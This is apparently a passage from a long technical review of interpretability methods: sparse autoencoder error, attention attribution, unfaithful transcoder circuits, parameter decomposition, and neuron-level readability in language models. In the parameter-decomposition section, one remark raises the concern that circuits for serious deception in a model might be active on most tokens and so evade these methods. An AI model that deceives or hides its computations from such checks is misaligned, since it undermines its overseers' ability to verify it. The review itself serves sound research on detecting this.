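Some of the remainder probably consists of rare features that a larger dictionary would find, and that part is less worrying. But Gao and colleagues found that their error measurements fitted a curve that levels off above zero much better than one that falls to zero. By their formula for GPT-4, an SAE with 32 active features per token leaves about 30% of the variation unexplained with a dictionary of 16 million features, and would still leave about 20% however large the dictionary became. They suggest that part of the activations may have some other structure, or none. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

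Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how predictable the error is. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of several open models and looked for a single matrix that would map an activation to the SAE's error on it. On held-out activations, such matrices predicted 15% to 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. The size of the error was more predictable still, and linear formulas explained 70% to 95% of its variation. Larger SAEs mostly had large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

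A missing feature would produce this kind of predictability. If a dictionary has no feature for chess, its error on chess text will include whatever the activation contains in the chess direction, and a matrix can compute that from the activation. The predictable part of the error did shrink as dictionaries grew. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when the number of active features was fixed. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part. Those trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less accurately and had less readable features, which suggests that this part contains fewer undiscovered features.

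The unpredictable part of the error still affects the model's behaviour, since restoring either part reduced the damage roughly in proportion to that part's size. Some of the unpredictable part comes from the SAE assigning the wrong strengths to features it already has, but a slower, more careful way of setting those strengths reduced it only slightly. Using SAE outputs from earlier in the model helped more, which suggests that some of the missing information can be found elsewhere in the network. Even the predictable half remains unexplained, because a matrix that predicts the error doesn't show what the error is for.

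### Why the model looked there

Freezing attention leaves out the key step in some computations. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph correctly traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't explain why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. They wrote the vector at each position as a sum of features and an error. Multiplying out the attention score then gives a sum over pairs:

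score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (feature *i* at the query) × (feature *j* at the key) × weight*ᵢⱼ* + terms with errors and constants

At the second "Aunt", the important heads attended partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts or uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" in those heads, the model gave common aunts' names instead. They had to do this in about 3% to 10% of all heads, but in fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, which suggests that other heads compensate here too.

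The method covers more of the model but produces a long list of terms. With 100 active features at each position, one head has 10,000 pairs to consider for every pair of positions. The terms also explain only a single score, while the attention a word receives depends on the scores of all the other words too. When Kamath and colleagues added attention features to their transcoders, errors built up until error nodes dominated the graphs. They switched to SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. This kept the errors smaller, but the arrows through MLP blocks were no longer exact and might hold only near the prompt under study.

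*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes sparse replacements for the attention layers and MLP blocks of a chess model. Each replacement explained more than 60% of the variation in the original's output. Attention in the middle layers was among the hardest to copy.

### The right output by another route

Error nodes measure how much a replacement leaves unexplained, but they don't show whether the rest is explained correctly, because a replacement can produce the right numbers in a different way from the model. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a transcoder with no error on its training text could still have learned a different function.

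Cross-layer transcoders are particularly prone to leaving out intermediate steps. Suppose a model infers Texas from Dallas at one layer and Austin from Texas at a later one. A faithful replacement needs an active feature for each step. A single "Dallas" feature that writes to both layers could produce the same outputs on that prompt, and the loss penalizes it less. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model that computes logical functions in known steps. The transcoder replaced chains of several steps with sums of one-step shortcuts, which matched the model's behaviour but obscured its actual computation.

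A replacement has to match the model's state after every layer, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the model's. A note on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread compares this to two sorting programs whose memory must agree after every step, which probably makes them the same program. But it also gives a small example, based on absolute values and repeated training data, in which a transcoder still uses a different mechanism from the original model.

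To test for this in a real model, Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the 18-layer model and its replacement in the same way and compared the results. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The agreement got much worse over further layers. Larger dictionaries, which leave less unexplained, were if anything slightly less faithful on this test. But the graphs' estimates of how strongly features influence one another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of removing features from the real model over a short range of layers. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but a small unexplained remainder doesn't show that the rest of the account is right.

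Making the outputs match better doesn't necessarily help either. In a 2025 review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe retraining a replacement for GPT-2 so that its predictions came closer to the original's. The gap fell from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Sometimes two methods give different accounts of the same task. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 has to continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found neurons that favour later years and suppress earlier ones, whatever the starting year. Goodfire's features for the same task are often much narrower. One affects the answer only when the starting year's last two digits are between 06 and 14, and another favours even years after odd ones, which is irrelevant to the task. The error nodes can't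 show whether the model really uses a collection of narrow rules or whether training for sparsity has split one general rule into pieces.

Explanations can also be wrong because features are mislabeled. Addition is simple enough that researchers can test a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found they had misread some features. For example, they thought one feature detected any sum ending in 5, but it detected a 6 and a 9 in the units column. Most features can't be tested this completely.

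### From one prompt to the whole model

An attribution graph covers one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call it an execution trace, because it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Combining many graphs into one account is difficult, partly because the active features differ from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

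Another approach ignores prompts and reads the connections between features directly. A virtual weight measures how strongly the direction one feature writes matches the direction another reads, and it is the same on every prompt. But millions of features share the residual stream, so almost every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. Even some of the largest virtual weights in the 18-layer model linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

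Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied this problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. Given "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts "E". Yet the largest direct virtual weight from the last token, "IN", is to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Turner and colleagues use the term "interference weights" for connections like this, which do nothing useful or make the predictions worse.

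The cause is superposition in the weights. The model has 4,096 possible tokens, so there are about 16.8 million direct connections from an input token to an output token. All of them pass through a residual stream of 256 numbers, and only about 2.1 million adjustable weights determine their values. Training can't set each connection separately, so creating useful ones also creates useless ones. Other parts of the model usually outweigh the push toward "utions", so it does little harm.

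Even with interference removed, the whole model would be hard to read because so many connections remain. Turner and colleagues wrote out all 331 million virtual weights of a model with 2.9 million weights, then removed the ones with the least effect on the output. Removing 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of weights in the model. In a random sample, nearly half of all virtual weights helped the predictions at least slightly on average, but about 2.4% of the connections accounted for 90% of the estimated benefit. That would still be about 8 million connections across the whole model, and the estimate ignores how removing many at once might change the effect of each.

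Per-prompt graphs avoid interference by showing only the features active on one prompt. Turner and colleagues conclude that an account of the whole model must handle interference, but that doing so is not enough. They suspect the problem is the choice of units, since the same network can need many connections between the units in one set and few between those in another. Some researchers look for better units by splitting the weights, while others argue that a model's own neurons work as well as learned features.

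## Splitting the weights themselves into parts

A transcoder is a second model with its own weights, so it can compute the right output differently from the original network. Parameter decomposition instead divides the network's own weights into parts that add up to the original weights, and learns which parts the network needs for each input.

### Parts that read and write

The parts are rank-one matrices, the simplest kind there is. A rank-one matrix is the product of two vectors, *u* and *v*, and it acts on an activation *x* like this:

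(*uv*ᵀ)*x* = (*v* · *x*) *u*

It reads how much of direction *v* the activation contains and writes that amount of direction *u*. If the activation contains none of *v*, the part does nothing. A whole weight matrix is then a sum of such parts:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Here Δ is the leftover, which is whatever the parts fail to reproduce.

There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, and some are more informative than others. The small network described earlier, which compresses five features into two dimensions, has a weight matrix with two rows and five columns, one column per feature. Two rank-one parts could reproduce this matrix, but both would generally be active whichever feature was present. With five parts, one per column, only one is active when a single feature is present. Parameter decomposition therefore allows more parts than the matrix has rows or columns,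 so it can separate features in superposition.

### Four demands

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, make four demands of the parts:

- The parts sum to the network's weights. Adding the leftover makes this exact, and training keeps the leftover small.
- The network needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
- On that input, any set of parts that includes the needed ones gives the network's output.
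- Each part is simple. Without this demand, the whole model could count as a single part. Even a rank-one part can combine two unrelated jobs, so training also penalises parts that the network needs often.

A second network learns to predict how much the model needs each part at each token, as a number *g* from 0 to 1. During training, a program turns each part down to some level between *g* and 1, where 1 is fully on, and compares the output with the original model's. The leftover always has a *g* of 0, so the program can turn it down by any amount. The training loss penalises both high values of *g* and changes in the output, so a part should keep a high *g* only if the model can't do without it.

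The third demand is much stricter than a test that removes all the unneeded parts at once. Suppose part A adds 5 to a word's score and part B subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so an account that omits both would pass the easier test. But removing either one alone changes the score by 5, so the third demand requires the account to list both.

The easier test would also accept a decomposition that has nothing to do with how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine one with a separate part for every text in the training data. Each part reproduces the model's output on its own text and is counted as unneeded on all the others. Removing the unneeded parts always leaves the right output, so this lookup table passes the easier test. It fails the third demand because turning on the parts for other texts would make the output wrong.

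Meeting this demand would also let researchers combine explanations of different prompts. If one prompt needs parts 1 to 200 and another needs parts 150 to 350, a model with parts 1 to 350 should give the right output on both. In principle, researchers could keep merging explanations of single prompts until they had an account of the whole model. Circuits found by removing heads and MLP blocks are not guaranteed to combine in this way.

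### From toy networks to a language model

Dan Braun and others introduced the first version of the method in early 2025. Each part was as large as the whole network, so a hundred parts took a hundred times as much memory as the network. This version estimated each part's importance from gradients, and those estimates can be badly wrong. Researchers also had to guess in advance how many parts an input would need.

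In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey switched to rank-one parts and tested their importance by turning them down at random. Given 20 slots for the five-feature matrix, the method found the five expected parts and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing. They also tried a network in which 50 neurons compute a function of each of 100 inputs. Both versions of the method split its first matrix into 100 parts, one per input. The older version also split the second matrix into 100 parts, but the newer one found 50 that act together as one large part. The researchers think the older version was wrong because of a bad guess about the number of parts. They had been unsure which answer to expect, even though the network has only one layer of neurons.

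Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the random version to GPT-2 small, but only for two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. They found 96 active parts. They warn that with so little data, parts that the sentences don't use can take on computation that the original model never performed.

Random removal also tends to miss the rare combinations of removals that change the output most. The 2026 version therefore adds an adversary, a program that uses gradients to search for those combinations. Training then adjusts the parts and their *g* values so that these removals change the output less.

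### A small language model in 9,972 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer with 67 million weights, which they had trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. Each layer has four attention matrices and two MLP matrices, so the model has 24 in total. They allowed for 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 ended up in use. On average, the model needs 205 parts at each token, or 2.1% of those in use.

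The decomposition leaves out the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors and, in this model, also turns the final vector into scores. The table contains about 39 million of the model's 67 million weights, so the decomposition covers less than half of them.

Even for the other 28 million weights, the full list of parts is hardly a summary. Describing one part takes 1,536 numbers in an attention matrix or 3,840 in an MLP matrix, so describing all 9,972 parts takes between 15 and 38 million. The description is much shorter for a single token, because the 205 parts needed there take fewer than 0.8 million numbers.

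The researchers then measured how well the model worked without the leftover and with various parts turned down:

| Version of the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts on, no leftover | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded parts turned down at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only the needed parts | 2.94 to 3.02 | 8.0% to 11.8% |

The range in the last row depends mainly on how high *g* has to be for a part to count as needed. With only the needed parts, the model is about as good as the original was a tenth of the way through training. The roughly 9,800 parts counted as unneeded at a typical token must therefore contribute something useful together. The score is similar to the 10% for a sparse autoencoder at one layer of GPT-4, but this decomposition replaces all 24 matrices at once. Bushnaq and colleagues caution that the comparison assumes both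 models used their training compute with similar efficiency.

The adversary did far more damage than random removal, even though it never changed a part that the account lists as fully needed. After 20 steps of search, the divergence from the original's output probabilities was 0.83, so the words the original expected were typically about 2.3 times less likely. The divergence rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, when those words were almost 100 billion times less likely.

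The third demand is therefore met only against random removal and fairly weak adversaries. Bushnaq and colleagues expect to do much better, but they don't think complete robustness is desirable. A persistent adversary can exploit random interference between parts that play almost no role, and an account that listed all of them would be far too long. They suggest requiring only that a decomposition withstand the removals someone might realistically make. This standard is sensible for editing a model, but it doesn't help much in checking whether an account is complete, because nobody knows in advance which removals would reveal a gap.

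The number of parts is fairly stable. When the researchers varied the number of slots from half to four times the original, between 6,500 and 7,000 parts were in use each time, by a slightly different count, whereas transcoders filled nearly all their slots. But the parts themselves vary from run to run. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the best-matching parts from runs with different random starts had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Some of this variation is harmless, because a group of parts that always act together can be divided in many ways without changing their sum.

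### Attention that spans several heads

Parameter decomposition also covers attention, which most attribution graphs take as given. The query and key matrices are sums of parts, so an attention score is a sum over pairs of query parts and key parts. In the second layer, one such pair makes several heads attend to the word just before the current one. The model needs both parts at more than 96% of tokens. Removing the query part greatly reduced attention to recent words, while removing any other query part had little effect. A list of heads would have included only one "previous-token head" in this layer and left out the other heads that contribute.

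The training favours parts that the model seldom needs. A commenter on the researchers' forum post, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, worried that this is the wrong bias for safety, because the circuits behind serious deception might be active on a large share of tokens. One of the researchers replied that the method still found the previous-token pair, which is active almost everywhere. But the researcher accepted that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them at every token.

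### Six parts or 150

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of parts that keeps this prediction likely, first without the adversary and then with it.

Without the adversary, the researchers needed only six parts, which form two paths. In one path, parts in the first MLP block respond to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries the information that she is female to the position of "lost". In the other, parts in the third MLP block respond to "lost" as a verb and make a pronoun more likely. The six parts alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model did. They also worked on "The lady lost". When the researchers ran the princess sentence using the six parts they had found for "The prince lost" instead, the model predicted "his", which suggests that it defaults to male pronouns.

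The six parts are enough to produce "her", but they don't suppress other paths that would produce different words. When the adversary could turn other parts back on by any amount, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts. Under attack, these gave "her" a probability of 0.443, so even this larger set leaves something out. The strongest paths among the 150 parts were almost exactly those in the six-part explanation. The researchers didn't try to explain all the other paths.

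They conclude that most published circuits probably have the same weakness, because the searches that found them didn't use an adversary. A circuit can pick out the most important paths correctly and still contain only a few percent of the parts that matter.

### Graphs that can't be run

To trace these paths, Bushnaq and colleagues drew graphs in which each arrow shows how strongly one part influences another:

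influence = gradient × activation of the earlier part × its *g*

The gradient here excludes effects that pass through other parts on the way.

An influence doesn't specify how a part's activation is computed. Suppose a part's activation depends on two earlier parts, each with an activation of 1 and a *g* of 1. Whether it is the sum or the product of their activations, both gradients are 1, so both arrows have a value of 1. But if one of the earlier activations falls to 0, the sum falls to 1 and the product to 0, so nobody could predict the new activation from the arrows.

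Bushnaq and colleagues say that a full explanation should be an algorithm that someone could run in place of the model, and they acknowledge that their graphs can't produce an output without it. The parts can run, because together with the leftover they make up the original matrices. But the researchers haven't worked out in detail how the parts interact when a neuron applies its nonlinear function to the sum of their contributions. Their first measurements suggest that these interactions are simpler than they might have been.

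Even if the leftover were zero, with every weight assigned to a part, researchers might still not know what the parts compute together.

### Rewriting a part by hand

If researchers have understood a part correctly, they should be able to predict the effect of changing it. Bushnaq and colleagues found several parts in the third MLP block that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. In one of these parts, they kept the read direction and replaced the write direction with the one that raises the score for the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

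The researchers compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. Trained on 947 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the edit, both near emoticons and in text generally. With only ten examples, LoRA had fewer side effects near emoticons but more elsewhere. The researchers also say they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few parts devoted to it. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same model, reports better results after switching to a single part whose label mentioned only German.

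Vigouroux and Sharkey made a more demanding edit to a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding weights. The model had memorised two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". The researchers found parts specific to each line and swapped the write directions in two pairs of them. The model then completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training had only involved turning parts down, never swapping them. The researchers tried only these two pairs.

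### Backups in the leftover

Under the four demands, an account must list two parts that cancel, but it can omit a backup. Suppose A and B can each do the same job, as in an OR gate, and the account lists only A as needed. Every test then keeps A on, so removing B never changes the output. Omitting B also helps the account meet the second demand, because it lists one fewer part.

Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for such omissions in July 2026. Their method decomposes only what the model needs to process a chosen kind of text and puts everything else in the leftover. They applied it to the four-layer model's processing of CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. This took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 parts. On their own, those parts imitated the model fairly well on CSS and badly on everything else.

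To find hidden backups, they removed each part twice, once from the full model and once from the circuit of needed parts alone. If the removal barely affects the full model but clearly damages the circuit, something outside the circuit is probably compensating in the full model. They first tried this on a toy network trained to copy a number by two routes, either of which was enough. The decomposition had missed many of the duplicate parts. The CSS decomposition showed early signs of the same problem, but the one for the Python lines did not. The test works for only a small fraction of parts, so it can't show how common the problem is.

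Nobody has solved this problem for full decompositions either. It matters most when someone wants to erase a fact or an ability, because they could delete every listed part and still leave a working backup.

The choice of text also affects how many parts the account includes. Accounting for the beginnings of the two Python lines took 77 parts in a targeted decomposition of the four-layer model, but 1,708 in its full decomposition. Parts that always act together on a narrow set of texts can merge into one, and only more varied text would separate them. Neither figure is simply the number of mechanisms the model uses on those lines.

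### Larger models

In their forum post of May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The first results on larger models are less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried the adversarial method on one matrix in Gemma 2 2B and one in Qwen3 8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion weights. They showed a language model four texts on which a part was active and one on which a different part was active, then asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. For parts found by the adversarial method, the language model was right 20% of the time on Gemma and 22% on Qwen.

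Cao and colleagues' own method scored 62% and 57%. It ties each part to a feature of the activations, so the part is on only when the feature is active. It trains the parts to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, not that of the whole model. The researchers also used it on all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small and found parts that match several steps of the indirect-object circuit. They ran the comparison between the methods themselves, and better tuning might help the adversarial method.

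Their method gains this readability partly by dropping two of the four demands. The parts don't have to sum to the weights, so a set of readable parts can omit some of the matrix. The method also doesn't have to preserve the output whichever unneeded parts are removed, so explanations of different prompts may not combine. Without those demands, the method differs little from the replacement models it was meant to improve on, and Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of it.

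## Reading individual neurons in large models

Transcoders, sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition rest on the belief that a model's own neurons are too tangled to read. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability start-up Goodfire argues in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief came from misread evidence, some of it his own.

If he is right, an account of a model wouldn't need a second model. The output of an MLP block is exactly the sum of what its neurons add, so an account based on neurons has no error nodes. Any gaps would be in the descriptions of the neurons or in the parts of the model that have no neurons.

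### Cats, cars and a V shape

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that the network had too few neurons to give each feature its own, so two unrelated features shared one through superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts have in common.

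Cammarata also withdraws a second piece of evidence. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a car detector that seemed to spread its signal over several dog neurons. They thought the network stored the car signal there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with the same shape.

Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 made sense. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. When he used newer architectural features but kept the size and training data the same, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories rather than being harder to interpret, which suggests that a shortage of neurons wasn't the cause.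 For example, a small network had a single car neuron where a larger one had many neurons for specific cars.

These experiments are good evidence that superposition doesn't explain the messy neurons in InceptionV1, but they don't show that it is absent from language models. Even if every neuron in a language model had a single function, the neurons would still far outnumber the entries in the residual stream, so the directions they write to it would have to overlap. That kind of overlap caused the useless connection from "IN" to "utions" in Turner and colleagues' small language model. Some evidence also suggests that individual neurons combine several things. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) developed a method that splits the weights of single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B into several directions, each tied to a small set of words.

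### How one job branches

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's use branches out from its first pattern during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but each step follows from the one before.

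Cammarata has watched neurons develop this way during training and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and tracked the hardest-to-interpret neurons he could find, they too had grown into neighbouring territory.

This explains how a neuron came to respond to several things, but a complete account still has to list each one. Researchers also risk finding connections after the fact, because a few plausible steps can link almost any two ideas. A stricter test would be to predict a neuron's next branch before training produces it, or to check whether networks trained from different random starts develop the same combinations.

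### The 90% figure

Cammarata gives preliminary results from Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

The neurons described earlier can't output negative numbers, but those in most newer models multiply two values together, so their output can be positive or negative. Each sign is called a pole, and a neuron's two poles can have different jobs. If 90% of poles have one job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only 81% of neurons would have one job at each pole, and many of those would still have two jobs in total.

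The figure also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata doesn't count a neuron as mixed merely because its weaker activations cover related subjects. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him. A stricter judge might split these up, or might separate similar idioms in two languages. The audit's software also made some neurons look more mixed than they were. It looked only at the text before a token, so it listed unrelated jobs for the *Titanic* neuron when the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". When Cammarata examined small sets of neurons more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures. He says readers shouldn't treat any single score as precise.

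Earlier results were much worse. In 2023 Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. That year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and definitions have changed since then, so the rise to 90% doesn't show how much more interpretable the neurons themselves have become.

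### Descriptions that an AI agent can test

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), replaces much of this judgement with measurement. It examines Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

They first asked how many neurons matter at a time. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

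They then traced, across many different texts, which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later neurons used its output, and grouped similar patterns into "modes". Two texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron interacts with other neurons in a similar way in both. Most neurons had either one mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were polysemantic even by this definition.

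Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

| Test | What a model does with the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Predicts whether the neuron will fire on a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulation | Predicts how strongly the neuron fires at each token | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron |
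| Input synthesis | Writes text to activate the neuron | Stronger firing than on any text in a 10-billion-token corpus |

Input synthesis is the most impressive of the three, because a description that only fitted the examples the agent had seen wouldn't help anyone write a better example.

The detection score is less impressive than it looks, because random text is easy to rule out. Strong firings are rare, so even a small error rate would produce many false alarms. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it does and 5% of those where it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the judge would find 95 of the 100 real cases and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

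The simulation score applies only where activations are high, and it measures how much of the damage that the test could undo is undone by the simulated activations. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the test could undo at most 0.008 of that increase. A score of 73% would mean that the simulated activations undid about 0.006.

Tests like these also need a control. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a neuroscience study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent signs of social emotion. They point out that common interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Tigges and colleagues therefore include a baseline of random directions, which mix many neurons in arbitrary proportions.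 A capable agent might find a tidy description for almost anything, so neurons are special only if they clearly do better than these random mixtures.

### Circuits made of neurons

Describing each neuron doesn't show which ones the model needs for a particular task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) investigates which neurons Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do".

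They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the top ones on 40 new pairs. They ran the model twice, once with every neuron outside the circuit fixed at its average activation and once with the circuit's own neurons fixed. If *m* is the score for the right verb minus the score for the wrong one, both results use the same formula:

(*m* in the test − *m* with all neurons fixed) / (*m* in the full model − *m* with all neurons fixed)

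The first run gives faithfulness, which should be 1. The second gives what Arora and colleagues call completeness, which should be 0 because nothing outside the circuit should be able to do the task. If *m* is 4 in the full model and 0 with every neuron fixed, a circuit that reaches 3.8 alone has a faithfulness of 0.95. If the model reaches 0.2 without the circuit, completeness is 0.05.

About 200 neurons, out of roughly 459,000 in the model, came close to perfect on both measures. (The count treats the same neuron at two tokens as two neurons.) Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons because researchers had used the output of the MLP block, where the neurons' contributions are mixed together. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and the RelP method of estimating effects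 closed the remaining gap. Arora and colleagues also reproduced the Dallas example, finding small groups of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state. Changing those neurons' activations changed the model's answer.

This removes much of the practical case for preferring learned features, at least on these tasks. But the second measure tests completeness for only one task, and the sentences follow four templates. Li and Subramani found that few of the same neurons recurred on more varied prompts.

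### Two very different percentages

The essay drew attention outside the field. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) lists OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among the essay's admirers. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership.

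Other researchers were less impressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises their reactions, which MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

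Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said that the work is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The essay is labelled a working hypothesis. The companion study appeared about three weeks after these reactions and partly answers Potts, since it includes measurements that others can check. It does less to answer Nanda, whose team had already given up ambitious reverse engineering for more practical goals, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains.

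Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% probably differ so much because they measure different things. Cammarata counts poles with a recognisable function. Hilton's organisation wants explanations good enough to estimate how often a network fails. By that standard, its 432-weight network remains unexplained, even though researchers know what five of the neurons do. Nearly every neuron in a model could therefore be labelled while most of the model's computation remained unexplained by Hilton's standard.

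### Weak activations

The 92.2% of activations that Tigges and colleagues set to zero clearly do something, so a complete account can't leave them out. Setting them to zero raised the loss by 2.9%, and small rises can hide large gaps, as Bushnaq warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024). The four-layer model that he and his colleagues later decomposed gives a rough sense of scale. In that model, a rise of 0.4% meant recovering 82% of the pretraining compute, and a rise of 4.8% meant recovering 27%. A rise of 2.9% would fall somewhere in between, though the figures for a much larger model could be quite different.

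The sparsity figure also comes from only some of the neurons in one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that, in addition to the experts the router chooses, the model has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. If the shared expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. When all the neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

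The group applied the same limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number:

| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
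| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose about twentyfold. The number matters more for a full account, because even if every neuron had a good one-line description, an account of a single token in the largest Gemma 3 model would have 286,000 lines.

### The router's share of the work

Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more specialized than they are. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that neurons inside experts are consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary MLP blocks, and that the difference grows as the router chooses fewer experts. One explanation is that a neuron that receives fewer kinds of input is less likely to respond to several unrelated things. But the router may also do some of the sorting that a description attributes to the neuron.

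inneratom-ai tested this in two models by grouping tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router. The neurons then looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent cleanness came from sorting the tokens. The group hasn't yet run this test on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. Cammarata, for his part, finds mixture-of-experts and ordinary models about equally readable. In either case, "fires on legal terms" is an incomplete description of a neuron if the router sends it little except legal text, and a complete account would need a separate explanation of the router.

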